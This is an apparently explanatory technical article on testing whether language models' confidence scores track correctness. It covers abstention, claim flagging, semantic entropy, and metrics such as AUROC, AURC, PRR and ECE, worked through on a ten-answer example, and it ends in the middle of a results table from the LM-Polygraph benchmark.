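# Testing whether language models' confidence scores track correctness, for abstaining from answers and for flagging false claims

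## Confidence scores, abstention and claim flags

Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers need some other sign of which sentences to check. A confidence score is a number that a system attaches to a model's answer, or to a single statement in a longer text. It should be higher when the answer or statement is correct. Many researchers instead compute an uncertainty score, which should be higher for errors. The system can use either score to withhold doubtful answers or flag doubtful statements, provided that the score separates correct answers or statements from incorrect ones.

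### One question and one biography

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that is asked for the target of Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, several times with identical instructions. Sometimes it names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The two answers differ by one letter and look equally expert. If a confidence score falls below a threshold, the system can withhold the answer and pass the question to a person, search for documents, or say that it has no reliable answer. This is selective prediction, also called selective generation when the output is free text. Coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

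Suppose a model writes a one-sentence biography: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and died in Paris in 1934." Only the place of death is wrong, since she died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. Withholding the sentence would also remove the true facts, and a single score for the whole sentence would not show readers which part is false. The system therefore splits the text into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, scores each one, and flags those with low scores. Flagging a true claim leads to an unnecessary check, but failing to flag a false one may be worse than using no flags at all, because readers assume that unflagged claims have been approved.

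In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment that covers both uses. They collected 99 trivia answers each from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, with a stated confidence for every answer. They also had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and state its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of those 100 claims, contradicted five and could not settle twelve. Mean confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. Five false claims are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they illustrate the difficulty of flagging. They scored lower on average, yet each still looked believable on its own.

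### Where scores come from

The scores that need the least computation use token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the product over the tokens it actually wrote is the maximum sequence probability (MSP). In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) criticize many studies for omitting this baseline, which is often hard to beat on short answers. The product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so perplexity uses the average log-probability per token instead. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability across the possible tokens at each position, and the average or maximum over positions gives the score. To score a single claim in a biography, one can do the same calculations on that claim's tokens alone.

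Token probabilities mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" with no uncertainty about the city. Claim-conditioned probability is one attempt to fix this. It swaps in alternative tokens from the model's predictions and checks whether they would change the claim's meaning.

In a second family of methods, the system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures disagreement in meaning. It groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question, then computes the entropy of the distribution over groups. Ten answers in one group give an entropy of zero, an even split between G12C and G12D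 gives about 0.69, and ten different meanings give about 2.3. The original version weights the groups by token probabilities. A discrete version counts the answers in each group instead, so it requires only the answers' text, and it performed about as well in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. The method requires ten generations for each question, plus the comparisons between them.

Sampling methods are hard to apply to biographies because a second draft may cover family where the first covered career, and a fact missing from one draft is not necessarily in dispute. Vashurin and colleagues leave these methods out of their claim-level tests for this reason. Farquhar's group instead tested each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered each question three times from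 scratch, and a claim's score was the average entropy across its questions.

Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model. It can state a number along with its answer, which takes no extra call. Alternatively, a second prompt can present the finished answer and ask whether it is true. The score is then the probability the model gives to the word "True", known as P(True). Both scores depend on how the question is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and either put the confidence question in equivalent words or asked for the chance of being wrong and subtracted it from one. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and these changes alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A test of one wording therefore does not show whether scores from another wording track correctness.

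A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on hidden states from answers whose correctness they know. A trained probe takes little compute to run, but training requires labelled examples, and the probe may learn features of the subjects in those examples. Some density-based methods instead use hidden states to measure how far a new input lies from a set of training inputs.

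These families differ in the access they require. Probes need the hidden states, so outsiders can build them only for models whose weights are public. MSP, perplexity, token entropy, P(True) and the original semantic entropy need token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Methods that use the model's stated confidence score or count agreeing samples need only its text output. Researchers call these text-only methods black-box and the rest white-box, though some surveys class methods that use token probabilities as grey-box.

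### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be good in either of two ways. It can rank well, placing right answers above wrong ones, or it can be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives an example of calibration without ranking: a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. Its calibration is perfect, but its score is useless for choosing which answers to withhold. Conversely, a model that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 ranks them perfectly, but anyone who reads those scores as probabilities will be badly misled. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a similar pair of toy cases to argue for testing both properties, since earlier work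 on semantic scores had mostly tested ranking.

Whether a confidence score needs calibration depends on how it is used. Ranking is enough for a help desk whose staff can take over one question in five, because it withholds the lowest-scoring fifth whatever the scores are. It is also enough for a fact-checker who has time for twenty claims and starts with the lowest-scoring ones. Calibration matters when the score has to serve as a probability, as when a page prints "70%" beside a claim or an operator releases only answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. Labelled examples of the same kind of question can partly replace calibration, because the operator can use them to find which raw score corresponded to a 10% error rate. But all of these uses need ranking. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) makes the point that calibration alone does not make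 a score useful for software gates, which treat it as a probability of correctness.

Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. Given some labelled data, one can fit a curve that converts raw scores into realistic probabilities, but if the curve always rises, it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Grimbly tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on exam questions in 16 African languages, and measured what share of the questions a model could answer, most confident first, before its error rate exceeded its own error rate in English. The average was 7.6%, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Recalibrating each language separately brought the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies but did not change that share. Some conversions can make the ranking worse. Vashurin and colleagues compare one that sorts scores into bins, which can change the order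 of answers unpredictably, with a smoother one that they designed to preserve the order.

### What goes into a test

Every test of a confidence score combines questions, a model's outputs, the scores, correctness labels, a metric and a data split. These parts interact, and much of the disagreement between published results comes from differences in parts that readers may take for granted.

The questions set the subject and the difficulty, but the outputs have to come from the model under test. This is difficult when human labels already exist for older texts. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 scores on three older open models and used one such labelled collection. The labels would not have matched new answers, so they fed the stored answers back through the models that had written them to recover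 the token probabilities. Some earlier work had scored one model's text with another model's probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues object to this because the second model might never have written those words.

A correctness function labels each output as correct or incorrect. It may count words shared with a reference answer, apply a trained similarity model, or prompt another language model to decide (LLM-as-a-judge). Any grading mistakes carry over into everything computed from the labels. The function also determines what "correct" means. In one of the tasks that Agnimo's group used, an answer counts as incorrect if the supplied document does not support it, even if it is true. A claim-level test must also split the text into claims before grading them.

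The metric then summarizes the scores and labels in one number, which measures ranking, calibration or the quality of the answers that remain after abstention. The data split separates the examples used for fitting from those used for testing. Agnimo's group set aside 1,000 queries per dataset for the methods that need fitting and about 2,000 for evaluation, and in the document task kept all responses to one query on the same side of the split. An out-of-domain test is harsher because it uses a different subject, dataset, language or task from the fitting data. Even without such a test, Agnimo and colleagues found that the link between uncertainty and error varied widely across tasks and models, and was often weak. A claim that semantic entropy works therefore needs to specify the questions, the model and whose labels were used.

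### Why labels of correctness have to do

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines uncertainty as the spread of the model's possible predictions and points out that it has no ground truth. Testers therefore have to check how well a confidence score tracks something that does have one, usually correctness. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacle in the data, where a real case normally comes with one observed outcome, which does not reveal the probability behind it.

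They get around this by building artificial worlds. In one, fixed rules generate companies and determine which ones default on their debts, and a short memo discloses only some of the relevant facts. Because the rules are known, so is the exact probability of default given the memo (12.3% in one example), which can be compared directly with a model's estimate. This works for events that remain uncertain given the information supplied, but the target of sotorasib is a settled fact, so there is no correct percentage for a model to report.

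For factual answers, a test can only measure how well scores agree with correctness labels over many items. One wrong answer with a score of 0.8 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since a fifth of such answers should be wrong if its scores are calibrated. The test also needs a good number of errors, and strong models make few on easy questions. Meyer and colleagues had eight or nine errors per model, so they treat their intervals as descriptive.

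### Errors that every sample repeats

Methods based on disagreement cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has picked up a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, all ten answers form one group and the semantic entropy is zero, exactly as for a fact that the model gets right every time. No threshold on that score can therefore withhold the error and keep the fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They built their method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and do not offer it as a remedy for consistent mistakes.

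Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, which were all self-consistent in one set and all varying in the other. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

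| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy goes from excellent to useless on repeated errors. Values fall below 0.5 because these errors show perfect agreement by definition, while some correct answers do not, so the errors appear more reliable. The other families of methods also perform worse, though the probes decline least.

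In the Qwen and Llama models that Tan and colleagues compared, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size. Self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its errors on one question set. In the newer models that Meyer's group tested, all three extra samples repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These rates are not comparable, because three samples are more likely to agree than ten or fifteen, and the DeepSeek and Sonnet rates are based on very few errors.

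A second model helps catch repeated errors because models tend to have different misconceptions. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated one. Training a model to predict its own accuracy is less certain to help. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions. The learned confidence followed true accuracy on questions close to the training set. On more distant subjects, it mostly followed how consistently the model picked one option, so it was high for wrong answers that the model reliably chose.

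## Metrics worked through on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches a confidence score to each answer. Six answers are right and four are wrong, so its accuracy is 0.6. The table lists the answers from most to least confident. Each row shows the result if the system keeps that answer and all those above it, and withholds the rest.

| Answers kept | Lowest confidence kept | Is that answer right? | Errors kept | Coverage | Selective risk |
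|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | no | 1 | 30% | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.80 | yes | 1 | 40% | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.75 | yes | 1 | 50% | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.70 | no | 2 | 60% | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.60 | yes | 2 | 70% | 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.50 | no | 3 | 80% | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.40 | yes | 3 | 90% | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.30 | no | 4 | 100% | 0.400 |

### The risk-coverage curve

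Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, and each row of the table is one point on it. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answers 50% of the questions and gets 20% of those wrong. With a threshold of 0.60, it answers 70% and gets 29% of those wrong. The risk does not fall steadily as the system answers fewer questions. Withholding the tenth answer cuts it from 0.400 to 0.333, but withholding the ninth as well raises it to 0.375, because the ninth answer was right.

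An operator has to settle on one row, and whether an error limit met on these ten answers would hold on new questions is a separate problem. Researchers who compare scores usually want one number for the whole curve. The most common choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which goes back to *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018). For a finite set of answers, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as the average of the selective risks:

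AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

N is the number of answers, and R_k is the error rate among the k most confident ones. The last column of the table adds up to 2.511, so the AURC is 2.511/10 = 0.251, and lower values are better.

That number is hard to interpret without comparing it with the AURC of a perfect ordering and of a random one. A perfect ordering would put all six right answers first. The risk would be zero for six rows, then 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, which gives an AURC of 0.113. It cannot reach zero because at high coverage even a perfect ordering includes wrong answers. In a random order, the expected risk is 0.4 at every row, so the expected AURC is also 0.4. The score in the table is therefore about halfway between random and perfect. Some papers subtract the perfect value and report the excess, which is 0.138 here.

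Both reference values depend on accuracy. If a model is right 95% of the time, even random withholding gives an AURC of about 0.05, so a low AURC may reflect an accurate model rather than a good confidence score. AURC also weights all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that swapping two errors of different severity in the ranking leaves AURC unchanged. For example, a wrong drug dose at the bottom of the table could swap places with a wrong film date in the third row, and the AURC would still be 0.251.

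The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is one minus AURC, or 0.749 here, so it carries the same information, as Liang and colleagues point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) uses the abbreviation AURC for this accuracy version, where higher is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) computes the area by joining the points of the curve with straight lines instead of averaging the rows. With that method, and with the curve starting from zero risk, the ten answers give an AURC of 0.231 instead of 0.251. The gap between the two methods shrinks as the test set grows, but on small sets it can be as large as the differences between scores.

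### Counting pairs

AUROC does not depend on coverage. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one right answer and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answer ranked third by confidence has two right answers above it, the one ranked sixth has four, the one ranked eighth has five and the one ranked tenth has all six. That makes 17 correctly ordered pairs, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Four of the seven misordered pairs involve the wrong answer ranked third.

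Unlike AURC, AUROC does not depend on accuracy. If every right answer in the table appeared ten times, the model would be right 94% of the time and AUROC would still be 17/24. AUROC is therefore convenient for comparing confidence scores across models, but an operator cannot tell from AUROC alone how many errors will get through.

Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* that AUROC, unlike accuracy, cannot be averaged over subjects. Suppose that answers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 concern chemistry and the other five concern geography. Both right answers in chemistry rank above all three wrong ones, and all four right answers in geography rank above the single wrong one, so AUROC is 1.0 in each subject. Yet it is 0.71 for the ten answers together, because the chemistry errors have higher confidence than some right answers in geography. The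 relevant figure is 0.71 if one threshold has to serve both subjects.

### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) puts AURC on a scale where random ordering gives 0 and perfect ordering gives 1:

PRR = (AURC of random order − AURC of the score) / (AURC of random order − AURC of perfect order)

For the ten answers, PRR is (0.4 − 0.251) / (0.4 − 0.113), or about 0.52. The confidence score gives about half of the possible improvement over random rejection. A negative PRR means that withholding the least confident answers is worse than withholding answers at random. Some papers instead report a normalized AURC, which on the same range is one minus PRR, or 0.48 here.

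PRR also works when answers earn partial credit, as *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) notes, because it depends only on the average quality of the answers kept. AUROC requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, so Agnimo and colleagues had to count long answers with a quality grade below 0.5 as errors when they computed it, but could use the grades directly for PRR. In tests of flagging false claims, researchers often add PR-AUC, whose chance level is the share of claims that are false.

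### Reading the scores as probabilities

The metrics so far use only the order of the answers. The Brier score uses the confidences themselves. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared difference between each confidence and that outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The first answer adds (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, to the sum. The third, wrong at a confidence of 0.85, adds 0.7225, about a third of the total. The average, which is the Brier score, is 0.219, and lower is better. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into three parts, uncertainty, calibration and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here. Poor calibration adds to it, and resolution, which measures how well confidence separates groups of answers that are mostly right from groups that are mostly wrong, subtracts from it. A change in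 the Brier score alone does not show which part changed.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

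With two bins of five, the more confident half has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.05. The other half has an average confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.10. ECE is the average of the two, 0.075. The model is somewhat overconfident in both halves.

ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. The same ten answers give an ECE of 0.165 with five bins of two, and 0.395 with a bin for each answer. In a bin of one, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so almost any well-founded probability looks badly calibrated. With too few bins, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width by default and *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses fifteen, while Ye and colleagues use a smoothed version of ECE that avoids hard bin edges. Two papers' ECE values are comparable only if the binning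 and the number of answers are similar.

### Squaring every score, or giving every answer the same one

Squaring every confidence turns 0.95 into 0.9025 and 0.30 into 0.09. The answers stay in the same order, so AUROC, AURC and PRR do not change, but calibration gets worse. Average confidence falls to 0.728 in the upper half, where accuracy is 0.80, and to 0.27 in the lower half, where accuracy is 0.40. The ECE rises from 0.075 to 0.101, and the model goes from mildly overconfident to underconfident. The Brier score worsens from 0.219 to 0.231.

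*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes ranking as less useful for deployment than calibration, while Ye and colleagues treat calibration as secondary when the only decision is whether to act or abstain. If an operator sets the threshold from labelled examples, squaring the scores doesn't change which answers are withheld, because a threshold of 0.5625 now gives the same result as 0.75 did before. An operator who picks 0.5 without using labelled examples withheld two answers before the scores were squared and withholds five afterward.

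Taking square roots would undo the distortion here, but some scores can't be corrected this way. In Ye and colleagues' tests, P(True) did not rise steadily with accuracy. Outputs that scored around 0.2 were right about 75% of the time, those around 0.5 about 63%, and those around 0.8 about 90%. No order-preserving conversion can calibrate such a score, because the 0.2 group would have to move above the 0.5 group, which would in effect create a different score.

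Conversely, confidence scores can have an ECE of zero without ranking the answers at all. If all ten answers have a confidence of 0.6, they fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, which counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so AUROC is 0.5. PRR is 0. The Brier score is 0.24, only slightly worse than the 0.219 of the original confidences, so this metric barely distinguishes useless confidence scores from moderately useful ones.

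AURC also depends on how ties are handled. *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group, which gives the correct value of 0.4 for the constant score. A program that left tied answers in their listed order would return 0.251, wrongly suggesting that the constant score can rank answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found related flaws in two existing implementations. One treated tied answers as if each had its own threshold, which added noise. The other let the risk drop to zero after the last point on the curve, which favoured methods that gave many answers the same lowest score. Tie handling matters for language models because ties are common, for instance among answers with a semantic entropy of zero.

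In practice, ranking can also improve while calibration worsens. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model in stages to state a confidence for each claim it writes. On FactBench, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, AUROC rose from 0.563 after the initial fine-tuning to 0.648 after a later stage designed to improve calibration. Over the same stages, ECE worsened from 0.137 to 0.159 and the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.214. The abstract nevertheless cites a rise in AUROC as evidence of better calibration. Training also changed which claims the model wrote, so these figures do not isolate its effect on the confidence scores.

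### The dispute over AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives excessive weight to a few errors made with high confidence. An error enters the selective risk at its own row and stays in every row below. Its effect is largest near the top, where few other answers dilute it. An error at rank r therefore adds the following to the AURC:

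(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N) / N

With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the total, one in second place adds 0.193, and one in tenth place adds only 0.010. Moving an error from tenth to ninth place raises the total by 0.011, while moving it from second to first raises it by 0.100, although each move swaps only two adjacent answers. In the table, the error in third place contributes 0.143 of the total of 0.251, more than the other three errors combined.

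Because of this weighting, AUROC and AURC can rank two scores in opposite orders. For example, a score B could rank the same ten answers with one wrong answer first, then all six right ones, then the other three wrong ones. B misorders six pairs, one fewer than the table's score, A, so its AUROC is better, at 0.75 against 0.71. But its AURC is much worse, at 0.358 against 0.251, because the answer it ranks first is wrong.

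Traub and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging selective risk. Selective risk is the chance that a kept answer is wrong, which is what someone reading that answer wants to know. They argue that judging a score across all thresholds requires the chance that an answer is both wrong and kept, which they call generalized risk. It is the number of errors kept divided by all ten answers, so in the table it rises from 0 to 0.4 as coverage increases. The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage.

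A formula for this area follows from drawing two answers at random from a large collection. Let the first set the threshold, and ask how likely the second is to be wrong and kept. This can happen if the first answer is right, the second is wrong and the wrong one ranks higher. The chance of that is acc × (1 − acc) × (1 − AUROC), where acc is accuracy. It can also happen if both answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², and the second ranks higher, as it does half the time. Adding the two cases gives:

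AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

For score A, the first term is 7/24 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.07 and the second is 0.4² / 2 = 0.08, so the AUGRC is 0.15. The area under the generalized risk curve is also 0.15 when its points are joined with straight lines, but a plain average of the ten rows gives 0.17. A perfect ordering would have an AUGRC of 0.08 and a random one 0.20. Score B's AUGRC is 0.14, slightly better than A's.

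Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters on real data by comparing 13 confidence scores on six image-classification datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores made the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method scored better on AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and better ranking. The rival had made a handful of its 446 errors with very high confidence, which worsened its AURC. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. The study included no language models, but the criticism of AURC is general and not new. *LxCIM* (2025) cites a 2016 paper that criticized similar curves for overemphasizing confident predictions.

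There is a reasonable defence of AURC's weighting. The system withholds its most confident answers last, so errors among them are the hardest to keep out. If an operator keeps only the top two answers, score A gives no errors and score B gives one in two. An operator who plans to answer only a small share of questions should therefore prefer A, and AURC reflects that. The weights are not arbitrary either. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is an ordinary error rate with weights that average to one. In a large sample, an error at the median confidence has a weight of about 0.7, and one at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of about 4.6. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares this scheme to a weighting already used in training classifiers.

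They can also point out that AUGRC adds little to AUROC when the answers are fixed, as they usually are when researchers compare confidence scores for one language model. With accuracy at 0.6, the formula reduces to 0.32 − 0.24 × AUROC, so AUGRC ranks the scores exactly as AUROC does. It adds information only when accuracy varies, for instance between models or when a method changes the answers. For fixed answers, the dispute is therefore between AURC and AUROC, and it is an old one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recounts that some researchers recommended AUROC because areas under accuracy-coverage curves also depend on the model's accuracy. Others replied that a higher AUROC does not guarantee a better area, as scores A and B illustrate.

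The mislabelled images are harder to dismiss. Suppose a grader wrongly marked score B's top answer as an error. Correcting that label would cut B's AURC from 0.358 to 0.065. The AUGRC would fall less steeply, from 0.14 to 0.045. Automatic graders of free-text answers make mistakes, so when the AURC is poor, evaluators should check the most confident errors before blaming the confidence score. Reporting the selective risk at a few realistic coverage levels would also show where two scores differ, which a single area cannot show.

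### How much of the curve to count

PRR shares AURC's sensitivity to early errors only if it is computed over the whole curve. Agnimo and colleagues compute it over all rejection rates from 0 to 1. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* uses only the first 50%, on the grounds that rejecting more than half of the outputs is impractical. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to reflect the share of outputs containing hallucinations in each.

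Whether score A or score B does better can depend on the cutoff. The table below shows the average of the rows up to each rejection rate for both scores, with the random and perfect orderings cut off at the same point.

| Range of rejection rates | PRR of score A | PRR of score B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Up to 50% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Score B ranks three of the four errors last, so it is perfect for an operator who withholds up to three answers. But it ranks the fourth error first, which matters more as the range extends to stricter thresholds, and A does much better over the full range. B therefore suits an operator who can hand at most a third of questions to a person, while A suits one who answers only when nearly certain. A PRR value is ambiguous unless its range is stated, and values computed over different ranges are not comparable.

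Even so, different metrics often rank scores in the same order. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) compared mean token entropy, sequence probability and perplexity on 2,411 steps taken by an AI agent doing simulated household tasks. When computed on the agent's chosen actions, mean token entropy ranked first on both AUROC (0.710) and PRR (0.424), and perplexity ranked last on both. Computing the scores on the agent's reasoning instead changed the order, but it was again the same on both metrics.

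### Function calls: a consistent win on one metric

Ye and colleagues report a case where the metrics seem to diverge. They studied function calls, the structured commands a language model writes to operate other software, such as a request to a calculator with the numbers filled in. A wrong call can transfer money or delete data, so an operator may want to hold back doubtful ones. They tested eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Four test sets held single tasks of varying difficulty, four combined them, and two added requests that the available functions could not satisfy.

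One score, the MSP baseline, was the probability of the whole call. Much of a call is fixed syntax, though, so this score can fall when a model is uncertain only about which kind of quotation mark to use. Ye and colleagues therefore built a variant that counts only the meaningful tokens, those that determine which functions to call, how many, and with what parameters and values. They also tested semantic entropy, adapted to group together calls that differ only in the order of their arguments. The table gives averages over the eight models on the four single tasks combined.

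| Score | AUROC | PRR up to 30% | PRR up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-call probability | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Adapted semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The meaningful-token score had a higher average PRR than whole-call probability on all ten test sets, at both cutoffs. But when Ye and colleagues compared the two scores' AUROC model by model, the median difference favoured the meaningful-token score on four sets and whole-call probability on four, and was zero to three decimal places on the other two. None of these differences was statistically significant. They suggest that the meaningful-token score mainly improves the order among the most uncertain calls. PRR with a cutoff concentrates on those calls, while AUROC covers the whole range.

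The explanation is plausible, but the contrast is weaker than it looks, because the PRR comparison uses averages over models and the AUROC comparison uses medians of paired differences. On average AUROC, the meaningful-token score is also ahead on nine sets and ties on the tenth. Large gains on a few models could produce this pattern even if the metrics don't really disagree. Ye and colleagues did not test the PRR differences for significance, and they caution that the ten sets overlap, so the ten PRR wins are not independent.

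The same data contain a clearer reversal, involving semantic entropy. On all eight sets without impossible requests, whole-call probability has the higher average AUROC, but adapted semantic entropy has the higher average PRR up to 30%. Their average PRRs are nearly equal up to 50%. The reversal is possibly because the sampled calls often agree completely, which gives many calls a semantic entropy of zero. Semantic entropy then cannot rank the most confident calls against each other. AUROC penalizes this even if an operator would never withhold any of those calls.

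## The LM-Polygraph benchmark for withholding weak answers

LM-Polygraph is an open software library that computes many confidence scores on the same outputs, so researchers can compare the scores fairly. Vashurin and colleagues built a benchmark on it. The largest part of the benchmark tests whether a score helps a system withhold its weakest answers. Other parts test scores for claims in biographies and convert raw scores into confidences between 0 and 1.

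### Seven tasks with graded answers

The selective part uses seven datasets. CoQA has questions from a conversation about a passage, TriviaQA has trivia questions with no supporting text, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8k has school mathematics problems. The other three ask for summaries of news articles (XSum) and translations into English from French and German. Reference answers average three or four tokens in the first three datasets, about 30 in the summaries and translations, and 129 in the mathematics problems. Vashurin and colleagues use up to 2,000 test items from most datasets and set aside 1,000 training items for methods that need fitting.

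The LM-Polygraph benchmark tests 28 scores on the base versions of two open models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Stable LM 2 12B. It tests methods that need only text on the instruction-tuned versions of both models and on GPT-4o-mini, using CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU.

Answers to MMLU and GSM8k are either right or wrong, but a summary or translation can be partly good. The main measure for most of the other tasks is AlignScore, a trained model that estimates how well one text supports another. On the question sets, it checks whether the model's answer supports the reference answer, so a correct answer with an added explanation still gets a high grade. Word-overlap measures such as ROUGE-L give such an answer a low grade, and they give a high grade to an answer that differs from the reference only by the word "not". COMET, a model trained to judge translation quality, also grades the translations.

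AUROC would require a cutoff above which such grades count as correct. Vashurin and colleagues argue that earlier studies chose their cutoffs arbitrarily, so the results of those studies can't be compared. They use PRR instead.

### MSP on short answers

The table compares three scores. DegMat, short for degree matrix, is a sample-agreement method. It measures the similarity of every pair of sampled answers by using a language-inference model to estimate how strongly one implies the other. The uncertainty is one minus the average similarity. If six of ten samples have one meaning and four have another, with full similarity within each group and none between them, the uncertainty is 1 − (36 + 16)/100 = 0.48. Unlike semantic entropy, which treats each pair as either the same or different, DegMat can count two long answers as partly agreeing.

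Each cell gives the PRR for Stable LM and then for Mistral, over the first 50% of rejections.

| Task and quality measure | MSP | Semantic entropy | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, AlignScore | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.26, 0.29 | 0.37, 0.35 |
| TriviaQA, AlignScore | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.67 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.22, 0.39 | 0.35, 0.41 |
| GSM8k, accuracy | 0.35, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.48 | 0.27, 0.34 |
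| XSum, AlignScore | −0.09, 0.06 | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| French to English, COMET | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.27 | 0.29, 0.22 |
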